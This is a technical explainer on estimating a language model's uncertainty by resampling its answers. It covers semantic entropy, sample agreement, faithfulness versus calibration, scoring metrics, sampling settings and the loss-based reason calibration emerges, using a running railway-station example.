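# Measuring a language model's uncertainty by resampling its answers, and why models state their confidence poorly

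## Background: sampled answers, stated confidence and calibration

A large language model writes its answer one small piece of text at a time and usually picks each piece partly at random, so the same question can get different answers. Suppose someone asks a model ten times, each time in a fresh conversation, what year a provincial railway station opened. Six of the replies give 1912, three give 1913 and one gives 1908, all without a qualifier such as "probably" or "I think".

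Someone who saw only one of the ten replies would not know that the date was in doubt. Researchers call it resampling when they ask a model the same question repeatedly, in fresh contexts and with random sampling, to see how much its answers vary. They treat the spread of the answers as a measure of uncertainty. The spread often doesn't match the confidence the model states in words, as in the railway station example, and what the mismatch means depends largely on what causes the spread.

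### From probabilities to answers

Language models read and write text as tokens, which are words or fragments of words. Given the text so far, the network computes a score, the logit, for every token in its vocabulary. The softmax function then turns the logits into probabilities that add up to one:

$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

Here $z_i$ is the logit of token $i$, and $T$ is the temperature, a setting outside the network. At $T = 1$ the formula gives the network's own probabilities. Lower temperatures concentrate probability on the most likely tokens, and higher ones spread it more evenly. Suppose each year is a single token and the model gives 1912, 1913 and 1908 probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. These become 0.78, 0.20 and 0.02 at $T = 0.5$, and 0.47, 0.33 and 0.19 at $T = 2$. As $T$ approaches zero, the probability of the most likely token approaches 1, and the model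 answers "1912" every time. Greedy decoding, which always picks the most likely token, gives the same result. Ten identical answers at a very low temperature are therefore not evidence that the model is certain.

People outside the company that runs a model often cannot set its temperature. Microsoft's documentation for the OpenAI models it hosts says that reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before they answer, do not support temperature or token log-probabilities (the logarithms of the $p_i$). OpenRouter's *Claude 5 Sonnet Migration Guide* warns developers that Anthropic's Claude 5 Sonnet ignores any temperature they set. Experimenters must use such models with the provider's sampling settings. If the token probabilities are hidden too, resampling is the obvious remaining way to estimate the answer distribution, which is the probability that a model gives each distinct answer.

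Developers build these systems in stages. In pre-training, the network learns to predict what comes next in a vast collection of documents, which produces a base model. A base model that receives a question simply continues the document, which may mean giving an answer or adding more quiz questions. In post-training, developers turn the base model into an assistant by giving it dialogues between a user and an "Assistant" and adjusting the network so that the Assistant's turns come closer to what they want. In *The Persona Selection Model*, an essay from Anthropic, Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) distinguish the Assistant, a character in the dialogue, from the network that writes the character's turns. The distinction matters here because the network wrote the flat "1912" as a line for the Assistant, and the three different years might reflect uncertainty about the railway station or, on one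 account, uncertainty about what this character would say.

### Four quantities that are easy to confuse

One is the probability of a particular string of tokens. After each draw the software appends the new token to the text and runs the network again, so the probability of a whole reply is a product of the probabilities at each step. Liang, Ceccatelli and colleagues (2026), in *Where Is Uncertainty Observed?*, a survey of methods for measuring uncertainty in language models, write it as

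$$p(y \mid x) = \prod_{t=1}^{n} p(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

for a question $x$ and a reply $y$ of $n$ tokens. The product belongs to one exact wording. "10 cents" and "$0.10" are different strings with the same meaning, and each has its own probability. The model's 60% for 1912 might consist of 0.35 for the bare year, 0.15 for "It opened in 1912" and 0.10 for assorted longer sentences, so that no single string comes near 60%. Length drags the figure down as well: a twelve-token sentence in which every token has a probability of 0.95 has a probability of only 0.54 as a whole.

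Sample agreement is the share of resampled answers that mean the same as a given answer, regardless of wording, so it is 0.6 for "1912" and 0.1 for "1908". Each answer has its own value, whereas semantic entropy, a related score, summarizes the entire answer distribution in one number. Ten draws give only a rough estimate (the standard error on 0.6 is about 0.15). In *Can Large Language Models Faithfully Express Their Intrinsic Uncertainty in Words?*, Yona, Aharoni and Geva (2024) drew twenty answers and counted those that contradict the given answer instead of those that match it. The two methods treat vague replies differently, since "in the 1910s" does not mean the same as "1912" but does not contradict it.

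Stated confidence is the confidence a model's output expresses, as a number or as a hedging phrase. To put a number on phrases, Yona and colleagues define the decisiveness of a claim as the probability that a reader would assign to it from the reply alone. An answer of "1912" with no hedging has a decisiveness close to 1. They used a language model, Google's Gemini Ultra, to estimate decisiveness, and its scores broadly matched survey data on how people interpret expressions such as "highly likely" and "about even".

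The last of the four, accuracy, is the share of answers that are right, and the only one that requires an answer key. If the station opened in 1913, the model in the example has an accuracy of 30%, and its most frequent answer, with a sample agreement of 0.6, is wrong, which further sampling could not reveal.

### Two gaps

Stated confidence can depart from accuracy, and it can depart from sample agreement. These are separate failures.

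A model is calibrated when its confidence matches its accuracy, so that 70% of the answers it gives with 70% confidence are right. Lin, Lan and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents*, state the condition as $\Pr(Y = 1 \mid c = p) = p$ for every confidence level $p$ that occurs, where $c$ is the confidence and $Y$ equals 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. Calibration is a property of a collection of answers. A single wrong answer at 70% confidence is not a sign of miscalibration, because three in ten such answers should be wrong.

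Faithfulness is agreement between stated confidence and sample agreement, whether or not the answer is right. Yona and colleagues gave it a formal definition. For a reply that contains $n$ claims,

$$F = 1 - \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \left|\,\mathrm{dec}(A_i) - \mathrm{conf}(A_i)\,\right|$$

where $\mathrm{dec}$ is the decisiveness of a claim and $\mathrm{conf}$ its sample agreement. The flat "1912" scores $1 - |1 - 0.6| = 0.6$, and the flat "1908" scores 0.1. "1912, but I'm only about 60% sure" scores a perfect 1, even if the station opened in 1913. *Reinforcement Learning with Metacognitive Feedback Elicits Faithful Uncertainty Expression in LLMs* (2026) allows a stated number in place of $\mathrm{dec}$. Papers in this line of work refer to sample agreement as the model's "intrinsic confidence", a label that assumes rather a lot about what the spread of answers measures.

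A model can pass either test and fail the other. For example, a model might answer a hundred questions with 90% sample agreement on each, state 90% confidence every time, and get 60 right. It is perfectly faithful but overconfident by 30 percentage points. Another model might state 70% confidence on all hundred questions. On fifty of them, its sample agreement is 100% and every answer is right; on the other fifty, its agreement is 40% and 20 answers are right. It gets 70 out of 100 right, so it is perfectly calibrated, but its stated confidence is 30 points below its sample agreement on the first fifty questions and 30 points above it on the rest.

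In this last case, sample agreement matches accuracy exactly (answers are right 100% of the time where agreement is 100%, and 40% of the time where it is 40%), but the stated number doesn't convey that information. A faithful model is calibrated when sample agreement matches accuracy like this; otherwise, its stated confidence has the same error as the sample agreement.

If a model never hedges, its average faithfulness score equals its mean sample agreement, which can be high simply because the questions are easy. Yona and colleagues therefore group answers by sample agreement and give every level equal weight, a measure they call conditional mean faithful generation (cMFG). A model that is always decisive then scores 0.5, which they treat as the baseline for wording that ignores sample agreement. But a model that said "fifty-fifty" after every answer would score about 0.75, so a score above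 0.5 is by itself weak evidence that stated confidence follows sample agreement.

Most research tests uncertainty scores against correctness. Of the 159 papers that Liang and colleagues surveyed, 146 do this and six test faithfulness. The imbalance is a little odd, since faithfulness needs no answer key, so researchers can measure it on any set of questions.

### Three scores for comparing confidence with accuracy

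Suppose a model answers ten questions, once each. It states 90% confidence on five and gets three of them right. It states 60% confidence on the other five and gets two right.

Expected calibration error (ECE) sorts answers into bins by confidence and averages the absolute difference between mean confidence and accuracy in each bin, weighting each bin by its number of answers. In the example, the differences are $|0.9 - 0.6| = 0.3$ and $|0.6 - 0.4| = 0.2$, so the ECE is $0.5 \times 0.3 + 0.5 \times 0.2 = 0.25$. The best possible ECE is 0. The result depends on the bin boundaries, because overconfident and underconfident answers in one wide bin cancel out. Lin and colleagues warn that the choice of bins can change which of several methods scores best.

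The Brier score does without bins. It is the mean squared difference between confidence and outcome:

$$\mathrm{BS} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} (c_i - Y_i)^2$$

A right answer given at 90% confidence scores $0.1^2 = 0.01$, and a wrong one scores $0.9^2 = 0.81$. At 60%, the scores are 0.16 and 0.36. The scores for the ten answers add up to $0.03 + 1.62 + 0.32 + 1.08 = 3.05$, so their average, the Brier score, is 0.305. Lower is better, and a forecaster gets the best expected score only by stating the true probability.

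AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, measures discrimination, or how well a score ranks right answers above wrong ones. It equals the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting half. The example has five right and five wrong answers, which make 25 pairs. The right answer has higher confidence in 9 pairs, the two tie in 12, and the wrong answer has higher confidence in 4, so the AUROC is $(9 + 6)/25 = 0.60$. Random scores give 0.5 on average, and a perfect ranking gives 1.

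The table applies the three scores to the same ten answers under different statements of confidence.

| Stated confidence | ECE | Brier score | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% on five, 60% on five | 0.25 | 0.305 | 0.60 |
| 60% and 40% on the same two groups | 0 | 0.24 | 0.60 |
| 50% on all ten | 0 | 0.25 | 0.50 |

Lowering the numbers in the top row to match accuracy removes all the calibration error without changing AUROC, which depends only on how the answers are ranked. Stating 50% for every answer is also perfectly calibrated. It is useless for deciding which answers to check, but it still gets a better Brier score than the overconfident original. This follows from an old decomposition, in which the Brier score equals a penalty for miscalibration, minus a reward for separating likely from unlikely answers, plus a term that depends only on overall accuracy. For the top row that is $0.065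 - 0.01 + 0.25$, so overconfidence raised the score more than six times as much as separation lowered it.

Liang and colleagues found that 81 of the 146 papers on correctness report only ranking measures, and that some describe ranking results as calibration. A high AUROC for sample agreement means that answers with more agreement tend to be right more often, but an answer with 60% agreement may still have more or less than a 60% chance of being right.

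### Missing knowledge and open questions

A model's sampled answers can differ even when all of them are good. Ask a model ten times to recommend a novel by Dickens, and it may name *Great Expectations* six times, *David Copperfield* three times and *Oliver Twist* once, the same split as for the railway station. Statisticians call uncertainty aleatoric when it lies in the question or the data and more learning would not remove it, and epistemic when it comes from missing knowledge. The uncertainty about the station is epistemic, because the station opened in one particular year and a model with better training data could give that year every time.

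The usual way to formalize the distinction is to imagine many models that all fit the training data. Total uncertainty is then the average uncertainty within each model plus the disagreement between models, and the disagreement is the epistemic part. This breaks down for language models because, as Lin and colleagues point out, a deployed system is a single trained network and has no other models to disagree with. Under the formula, all of its uncertainty is aleatoric, so the split between 1912, 1913 and 1908 would count as noise in the question.

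Kirchhof, Kasneci and Kasneci (2025), in *Position*, argue that the two categories of uncertainty are not clearly separated. They list seven schools of thought with conflicting definitions, and illustrate the conflict with a learner who has narrowed the possibilities to two, that an event always happens or that it never does. The learner's epistemic uncertainty is at its maximum if it is defined as disagreement between the remaining hypotheses, but close to zero if it is defined by how many hypotheses remain. The distinction is even less clear in conversation. If the town had two stations, the question about the opening year has two good answers, and knowing more about railways would not settle which one the user wants. A clarifying question would settle it, and so remove uncertainty that was supposedly irreducible.

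Yona and colleagues avoided most of this problem by trying to keep only questions with a single correct answer, using rules of thumb for one of their two datasets. On such questions, contradictory answers are at least a sign that the model is missing something. On questions that people actually type, resampling alone cannot show whether answers vary because the model lacks knowledge or because several answers are correct, as in the railway station and Dickens novel examples.

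## How resampled answers are turned into an uncertainty score

An experimenter draws $N$ answers to a question, groups the ones that mean the same, and computes an uncertainty score from the groups. *Semantic Uncertainty* (2023), the paper that introduced semantic entropy, calls these steps generation, clustering and entropy estimation.

Many experimenters also generate one reply to stand for "the model's answer" and use the random draws to judge it. Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, generated this reply at a temperature of 0.1. At that temperature, the model in the railway station example would answer "1912" 99.9% of the time. Others use the most frequent answer from the draws as the model's answer.

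### Deciding which answers mean the same

The simplest rule is to group answers that match exactly after some tidying. Arana, Carandang and colleagues (2026), in *When Models Hesitate*, extracted the last number from each reply to a maths problem and the option letter from each reply to a multiple-choice question. They also normalized number formats, so that 26 and 26.00 match. This method is repeatable and takes little computation, but it fails when the program extracts the wrong text. For example, a program that takes the last number from "It opened in 1912 and closed in 1964" extracts 1964, so the reply is grouped separately from a plain "1912".

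To group free-form answers by meaning, Farquhar and colleagues put two answers in the same group if each implies the other in the context of the question. The context matters because "Paris" alone isn't a statement, but as a reply to "What is the capital of France?" it implies "The capital of France is Paris". A natural language inference (NLI) model can run this test. It is a small network that takes two texts and returns the probabilities that the first implies the second, contradicts it, or does neither.

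*Diversity-Oriented Fine-Tuning for Uncertainty-Based Hallucination Detection* (Li, Dai and Li, 2026) describes the usual algorithm for grouping answers by meaning. The first answer starts a group. The software then checks whether each later answer and one representative of each existing group imply each other. If they do, the answer joins that group, and if it matches no group, it starts a new one. Checking one representative is enough only if two answers that match the same third answer also match each other. This is true of strict mutual implication but not always of an NLI model's verdicts.

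For biographies, Farquhar and colleagues used an NLI model that missed some entailments, so they relaxed the rule and grouped two answers if one implied the other and neither contradicted the other. Under this rule, the order of the answers can change the result. Suppose one of the six "1912" replies were "in the 1910s" instead. If this reply comes first, both "1912" and "1913" imply it and join its group, so nine of the ten answers count as the same. If it comes last, it joins the "1912" group, which then has six members, and "1913" keeps its own group.

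A general-purpose language model can also act as the judge. In their question-answering experiments, Farquhar and colleagues gave GPT-3.5 the question and two answers and told it to reply "entailment", "contradiction" or "neutral". Its judgments agreed well with those of human raters. But in one example, about the launch of BSkyB's digital television service, the method separated "1 October 1998" from "1998" because the year alone doesn't imply the date. It therefore marked a consistent set of answers as a likely confabulation, their term for an answer that is both wrong and arbitrary. If three of the six "1912" replies had said "4 May 1912", the same rule would cut the sample agreement of "1912" from 0.6 to 0.3. Separating the replies this way is a mistake if the person asked only for the year, but not if they wanted the day.

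Even perfect grouping can produce a misleading score. Ten replies of "I don't have that information" all mean the same thing, so the score indicates complete certainty. Farquhar and colleagues had this problem with GPT-4, which often declined to answer, so they set the uncertainty to its maximum whenever more than half of the answers contained "unknown", "unclear", "not available" or "not provided".

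More elaborate tests of meaning probably improve on exact match more for some kinds of answer than for others. Arana and colleagues concluded that grouping by meaning brings no measurable benefit for numbers, option letters and similar structured answers. That is plausible, but their comparison could not have shown much of a difference, because their version of semantic entropy also grouped answers by exact match.

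### From groups to a number

Sample agreement needs only a count. For an answer $a$,

$$A(a) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbb{1}[a_i \equiv a]$$

where the indicator equals 1 if the $i$-th draw means the same as $a$ and 0 otherwise. Six of the ten draws match "1912", so $A = 0.6$.

Semantic entropy uses the sizes of all the groups. In the discrete version, $p_k$ is the share of the draws in group $k$, and

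$$H = -\sum_{k} p_k \ln p_k$$

For the railway station, the entropy is $-(0.6 \ln 0.6 + 0.3 \ln 0.3 + 0.1 \ln 0.1) = 0.31 + 0.36 + 0.23 = 0.90$ nats. Some papers, including the one by Li, Dai and Li, use base-2 logarithms, which give 1.30 bits for the same answers. For ten draws, the minimum is 0, when all the answers agree, and the maximum is $\ln 10 = 2.30$ nats, when they all differ. A value of 0.90 corresponds to about two and a half equally likely answers, since $e^{0.90} \approx 2.5$.

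Entropy and sample agreement can rank questions differently by uncertainty. If a model answers "1912" six times and "1913" four times, the entropy is 0.67 nats. If the other four answers are instead four different years, the entropy rises to 1.23 nats, but the sample agreement of "1912" is still 0.6. Someone who only wants to know whether to trust "1912" may not care how the other four answers divide.

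The original version of semantic entropy weights the groups by the probabilities of the strings in them, where the provider reveals token probabilities:

$$P(C_k \mid x) = \frac{\sum_{s \in C_k} P(s \mid x)}{\sum_{s} P(s \mid x)}$$

The sum in the denominator runs over all the strings in the sample, and $P(C_k \mid x)$ replaces $p_k$ in the entropy formula. Suppose the ten replies contain four different strings: "1912" with a probability of 0.35, "It opened in 1912" with 0.15, "1913" with 0.25 and "1908" with 0.10. These add up to 0.85 because the model could also have written strings that are not in the sample. Dividing each group's total by 0.85 gives probabilities of 0.59, 0.29 and 0.12, and the entropy is 0.92 nats, close to the result from counting.

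A single draw of a string gives its exact probability, so weighting answers by probability can reduce the noise when answers are short. But it is easy to count a string's likelihood twice by adding its probability every time it appears, because likely strings already appear more often. If ten replies each gave only a year, and years with probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 appeared six, three and one times, their groups would get weights of 3.6, 0.9 and 0.1, which normalize to 0.78, 0.20 and 0.02. These are the probabilities at a temperature of 0.5, because both operations weight each year in proportion to the square of its original probability.

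Length also affects the weights, because long replies have low probabilities and so count for little. To offset this, Farquhar and colleagues average the tokens' log-probabilities instead of adding them, which is equivalent to taking the geometric mean of the token probabilities. They acknowledge that this adjustment has some empirical success but little theoretical justification. If "It opened in 1912" has four tokens, the adjustment raises its weight from 0.15 to 0.62, well above the 0.35 of the bare year. In their experiments, the discrete version performed about as well, and it needs only the text of the answers.

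When every draw agrees, sample agreement is 1 and both versions of semantic entropy are 0, whether the model has seen the fact many times or keeps repeating the same mistake. In *Semantic Energy*, Ma, Pan and colleagues (2025) proposed a score that can separate such cases. They reverse the sign of each token's logit and average these values over the answer to get its "energy". They then add up the energies within each group and divide by the number of draws. Lower energy is supposed to indicate a more reliable answer.

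The softmax function discards the overall level of the logits, which the energy score uses. Adding 5 to every logit leaves all the probabilities unchanged but lowers the energy by 5. In tests, the energy score did better than chance on questions where all the answers agreed. But the usual training objective depends only on the probabilities, so experiments have to establish any link between the level of the logits and the model's knowledge.

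### Voting over chains of reasoning

Wang, Wei and colleagues (2022), in *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models*, used resampling to get better answers to reasoning problems. The model writes out its reasoning before each answer. The experimenter samples many such replies, ignores the reasoning and takes the most frequent final answer:

$$\hat{a} = \arg\max_a \sum_{i=1}^{m} \mathbb{1}[a_i = a]$$

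Taking the most common final answer among the samples estimates which answer has the highest total probability over all the chains of reasoning that lead to it. Greedy decoding always picks the most likely next token, so it follows only one chain, which may be a bad one. "Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models" gives the example of a cyclist on a 60-mile trip who stops after 20 miles and again 15 miles before the end. The problem asks for the distance between the stops. With greedy decoding, Google's PaLM-540B subtracted only the first 20 miles and answered 40. Two sampled replies reached the correct answer of 25, one by subtracting both distances from 60 and the other by placing the second stop at mile 45 and subtracting 20.

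Sample agreement is the winning answer's share of the votes. Wang and colleagues found that it rose with accuracy and suggested using it to estimate uncertainty. It differs slightly from the spread over years in the railway station example because it also reflects mistakes in the reasoning. A model may have all the facts it needs and still give different answers because some of its reasoning chains contain an arithmetic error.

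Another method weights each vote by the probability of the whole reply. With length-normalized probabilities, PaLM-540B got 74.1% of a set of grade-school maths problems right, against 74.4% with a plain vote, because the replies all had similar normalized probabilities. With unnormalized probabilities, it got 59.9%. For long replies, counting seems to work at least as well as weighting, and it doesn't require access to the probabilities.

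### Checking a long answer piece by piece

Grouping complete answers by meaning doesn't work for long texts. For example, two page-long histories of a railway station will almost never mean the same thing. *SelfCheckGPT* (Manakul, Liusie and Gales, 2023) instead checks each sentence of a main passage against further passages that the model generates from the same prompt. Its experiments compared each main passage with 20 others from GPT-3.

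In their best-performing version, a language model reads a sampled passage and one sentence from the main passage, and answers yes or no to the question of whether the passage supports the sentence. "Yes" counts as 0, "no" as 1 and anything else as 0.5. The score for sentence $i$ is the average over the passages:

$$S(i) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N} x_i^n$$

Suppose the sentence is "The station opened in 1912", and six of ten sampled passages give that year while the other four give different years. The score is one minus the fraction of samples that agree, or 0.4. But long passages leave things out. If three of the six don't mention the opening, they no longer support the sentence, and its score rises to 0.7 even though no more passages contradict it.

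A cheaper version uses an NLI model and averages the probability of contradiction:

$$P(\text{contradict}) = \frac{e^{z_c}}{e^{z_e} + e^{z_c}}$$

where $z_c$ and $z_e$ are the NLI model's logits for contradiction and entailment. The formula leaves out the neutral class, which is awkward for passages that omit the fact. If the NLI model assigns 0.98 to neutral, 0.015 to contradiction and 0.005 to entailment, the passage counts as 75% contradictory.

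Manakul and colleagues describe three further variants. One measures how closely a sentence resembles the most similar sentence in each sample. Another generates multiple-choice questions from the main passage and checks whether the samples lead to the same answers. The third fits a simple word-frequency model to all the passages and scores each sentence by its rarest word, so a "1908" that appears in only one passage would raise its sentence's uncertainty score.

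A sentence may contain several facts, some right and some wrong, so Farquhar and colleagues measure uncertainty for individual claims. A language model splits the text into claims and writes, for each claim, six questions it could answer. The original model then answers each question three times. Farquhar and colleagues compute semantic entropy over each question's three answers plus the original claim, then average over the six questions. Regenerating the sentence would be simpler, but the new versions may differ just because they cover different topics, such as a person's family in one and their profession in another. They identify the questions, which sometimes miss a claim's obvious content, as the main source of errors.

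### Degrees of similarity

Hard grouping forces a yes-or-no decision on pairs such as "1912" and "4 May 1912". *Generating with Confidence* (2023) keeps the degrees instead. It treats the answers as points in a network and gives each pair a similarity $w_{ij}$ between 0 and 1, which it takes from an NLI model's probabilities. One of its scores is one minus the average similarity:

$$U = 1 - \frac{1}{N^2}\sum_{i,j} w_{ij}$$

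If the similarities are all 0 or 1, the railway station answers score $1 - (0.36 + 0.09 + 0.01) = 0.54$, which is the chance that two answers picked at random from the ten (with replacement) disagree. Another score estimates the number of distinct meanings from the eigenvalues of the graph Laplacian, a matrix built from the similarities. It equals 3 for the station answers when the groups are clear-cut and takes fractional values when they overlap.

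Liang and colleagues list many later variants. Some account for the direction of entailment, since "4 May 1912" can imply "1912" but not the reverse. Semantic Density, by Qiu and Miikkulainen (2024), sets the expected squared distance between two answers to $p_c + \tfrac{1}{2}p_n$, where $p_c$ is the probability that they contradict each other and $p_n$ is the probability that they are unrelated. The squared distance between unrelated answers is half that between contradictory ones.

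Other variants convert answers to vectors and measure the distance between them. This is risky for dates and numbers, because "It opened in 1912" and "It opened in 1913" share nearly all their words and may have almost identical vectors. Raising the similarity of these two answers from 0 to 0.5 would lower the score above from 0.54 to 0.36. The lower score might suit a tourist, who loses little if the year is off by one, but not a historian. A graded score avoids hard boundaries between groups, but someone still has to choose what counts as close.

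### How many draws, and at what temperature

Published experiments use quite different settings.

| Study | Random draws | Temperature | What is compared |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | 40 | 0.5 or 0.7 | Final answers, by exact match |
| Manakul and colleagues | 20 | 1 | Sentences with whole passages |
| Farquhar and colleagues, single-sentence answers | 10 | 1 | Whole answers, by mutual entailment |
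| Li, Dai and Li | 9 | 0.8 | Whole answers, by mutual entailment |
| Arana and colleagues | 5 | 0.7 | Final answers, by exact match |

The standard error of sample agreement is $\sqrt{p(1-p)/N}$, so halving it takes four times as many draws. Suppose the model's true probabilities for the three years are 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, so the true entropy is 0.90 nats. Samples of different sizes would then behave as follows.

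| Draws | Standard error of agreement for "1912" | Average entropy estimate | Chance that "1908" never appears |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.22 | 0.67 | 59% |
| 10 | 0.15 | 0.78 | 35% |
| 20 | 0.11 | 0.84 | 12% |
| 100 | 0.05 | 0.89 | Below 0.01% |

Sample agreement for a fixed answer is noisy but right on average. Discrete semantic entropy is both noisy and too low on average, mainly because small samples miss rare answers. According to Liang and colleagues, McCabe and colleagues (2026) showed that the weighted version also underestimates, and proposed a correction based on an estimate of how many distinct meanings exist. *Improving Uncertainty Estimation through Semantically Diverse Language Generation* (2024) instead proposes steering the model toward answers with different meanings. Steering changes how often each answer appears, so such a method cannot estimate the answer distribution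 from simple counts.

Small samples also give coarse scores. Five answers can form only seven combinations of group sizes, so the entropy has seven possible values, the lowest two being 0 and 0.50 nats. Arana and colleagues argue that this is enough for structured tasks, where the useful distinction is between full agreement and any disagreement. But a model that gives one answer 90% of the time will produce five identical answers in 59% of samples. Even ten identical answers are compatible, at the 95% confidence level, with a model that gives that answer only 74% of the time.

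Choosing an answer by vote takes fewer draws than measuring uncertainty, because only the winner matters. Wang and colleagues report that five or ten draws bring most of the improvement in accuracy. If "1912" has a probability of 0.6 and two other answers have 0.3 and 0.1, "1912" would win about 75% of votes with five draws and 84% with ten, with ties settled by a coin toss.

Temperature changes the quantity that the sample estimates, so drawing more answers can't compensate for it. For the railway station, lowering the temperature from 1 to 0.5 raises the probability of "1912" from 0.6 to 0.78 and cuts the entropy from 0.90 to 0.59 nats. At 0.7, which two of the studies in the table used, the three probabilities are 0.69, 0.26 and 0.05 and the entropy is 0.76 nats. Temperature also affects faithfulness. If a model says it is 70% sure of "1912", its stated confidence is within about one point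 of its sample agreement at a temperature of 0.7, but ten points too high at a temperature of 1.

The effect of temperature is harder to predict for longer replies, because it acts on every token, including those in the reasoning. Lower temperatures tend to hide alternative answers. As the temperature rises, the model eventually produces incoherent text that doesn't match any other answer.

Some sampling settings remove answers entirely. Farquhar and colleagues sampled at a temperature of 1 but also used nucleus sampling, which keeps only the most likely tokens whose probabilities together reach a threshold, which they set at 0.9. In the running example, "1912" and "1913" together reach exactly 0.9, so "1908" could never appear, and the entropy would be 0.64 nats. They nevertheless found that semantic entropy was not very sensitive to the details of sampling. Their tests depended on how the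 score ranks questions, and a change that lowers most scores together can leave the ranking largely intact. A reader still needs to know the settings to interpret 0.6 as a probability.

### Changing the question or the model

The methods described so far change only the random seed between draws. Liang and colleagues note that researchers can also vary the input or the network's parameters.

Varying the seed measures how one fixed network distributes probability over answers to one exact prompt. *Improving Uncertainty Estimation through Semantically Diverse Language Generation* derives semantic entropy from the standard theory for classifiers and calls it aleatoric uncertainty. That theory uses this label for any spread within a single network, whatever the cause.

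Varying the wording shows whether the answer depends on details that shouldn't matter. Suppose a model always replies "1912" to "When did the station open?" and always replies "1913" to "In what year did the station open?" Each wording by itself gives a sample agreement of 1 and an entropy of 0. Pooling the answers reveals an even split and an entropy of 0.69 nats. An experimenter who draws several answers to each of $M$ equally weighted wordings can separate the two sources of variation:

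$$H(\bar{p}) = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M} H(p_m) + I$$

Here $p_m$ is the answer distribution for wording $m$, $\bar{p}$ is the average of these distributions, and $I$ is the disagreement between wordings. In the example, the first term is 0 and $I$ is 0.69, so resampling with a single wording would have missed all the uncertainty.

Paraphrases need care because a small rewording can change the correct answer. "When was the station built?" and "When did the station open?" may have different answers, since a station may open a year after its builders finish. Hou and colleagues (2024), whose method is included in Liang and colleagues' survey, change the meaning on purpose. They have a language model write several clarified versions of an ambiguous question. If the town had two stations, each clarified question would name one of them. Answers that are stable within each version but differ between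 versions would suggest that the question is ambiguous, which resampling the original question could not show.

The method used to vary the answers matters, even for voting. Wang and colleagues reordered the worked examples in a prompt 40 times and took a vote among the greedy answers from LaMDA-137B, a Google model. This raised accuracy on grade-school maths problems from 17.1% to only 19.2%, while a vote among 40 randomly sampled chains of reasoning reached 27.7%.

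Varying the parameters comes closest to measuring epistemic uncertainty in the textbook sense. Researchers train several versions of a network, sample small changes to its weights, or put the question to different models. Disagreement between separate models may be good evidence that an answer is doubtful, but it can't show whether one of them states its own confidence faithfully, because it is a property of the group. If one model answers "1912" and four others answer "1913", there is reason to doubt "1912", but the other models' answers don't show how often the first model would repeat its own.

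### The cost in model calls

With exact match, ten draws for the railway station question require generating ten answers, or eleven with a separate low-temperature answer. Mutual entailment adds at most 90 checks, since ten answers that all differ make 45 pairs, and each pair is checked in both directions. A small NLI model can run these checks with little compute. If a commercial language model is the judge, the checks could cost more than generating the short answers they compare.

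Long texts take more work to score. The passages Manakul and colleagues tested averaged eight sentences, so using a language model to check one passage against 20 samples takes about 160 judgements, in addition to generating the samples. They recommend the NLI version as a compromise between performance and computation. Farquhar and colleagues extracted 150 claims from 21 biographies. With six questions per claim and three answers per question, that makes 2,700 answers, or about 129 per biography, not counting the calls that split the text and write the questions.

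Li, Fang and colleagues (2026) compared 16 methods for detecting false answers in their benchmark, *OpenHalDet*. They found that gathering the evidence often takes most of the computation, so they consider comparisons of accuracy alone incomplete. People who run a model themselves can save some of this computation by generating all the answers in one batch, as Li, Dai and Li did. Batching helps less with models that reason at length, because each answer needs its own chain of reasoning. People can also save computation by training a probe, a small classifier that estimates semantic entropy from the network's internal activations in a single pass, but they need access to those activations.

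## Why the spread of a model's answers tracks its accuracy, and what post-training changes

Resampling doesn't check answers against the world, so if answers with high sample agreement are right more often, the reason must lie in how the model learned to assign probabilities. For base models, a fairly good explanation starts from the pre-training loss function. Later stages of training often use a different objective, and the explanation then no longer applies.

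### Log loss rewards calibrated probabilities

For each token of the pre-training text, the network's loss is $-\ln p$, where $p$ is the probability it gave to that token. The loss is 0.51 nats for a token given a probability of 0.6, and 2.30 nats for one given a probability of 0.1. Training changes the network to reduce the average loss.

Suppose the network can't tell a set of contexts apart, and a particular token comes next in a fraction $q$ of them. If the network gives that token a probability of $p$ and its only alternative $1-p$, the average loss is

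$$L(p) = -q \ln p - (1-q)\ln(1-p)$$

which is lowest at $p = q$. If $q$ is 0.6, a network that gives 0.7 has an average loss of 0.696, and one that gives 0.6 has a loss of 0.673. Too little confidence is costly as well: giving 0.5 results in a loss of 0.693.

No network can memorize every date in its training data. For the dates it has partly learned, it gets the lowest loss by giving a probability of 0.6 to answers that are right 60% of the time. This is why 0.6 can be the right probability for 1912, even though the station opened in one particular year.

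### From tokens to meanings

The answer to a multiple-choice question can be a single token, such as "B", so if the token probabilities are calibrated, the answer probabilities are too. In free text, a model can express the answer "1912" in many different strings, and the loss function doesn't account for whether two strings mean the same thing. *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues, 2025) explains why calibration might carry over to whole answers anyway.

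In semantic calibration, a model's confidence is the total probability of all the strings that express its most probable answer. With infinitely many samples, the sample agreement of the most frequent answer would equal this total. A model is semantically calibrated if its confidence matches its accuracy, so that among questions where its confidence is 0.6, the most probable answer is right 60% of the time.

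Suppose a model has a confidence of 0.7 on a set of questions but gets only 60% of them right. It could reduce its loss by making every string in the leading group less likely:

$$\tilde{p}(z \mid x) \propto p(z \mid x)\, e^{\tau \cdot \mathbb{1}[z \text{ in leading group}]}$$

Setting $\tau$ to $-0.44$ lowers a confidence of 0.7 to 0.6 and reduces the loss by 0.023 nats per question, as in the calculation above. At $\tau = 0$, the slope of the average loss with respect to $\tau$ equals confidence minus accuracy. An adjustment of this kind can therefore reduce the loss if and only if confidence differs from accuracy at some level. Nakkiran and colleagues prove this equivalence for any way of grouping the answers.

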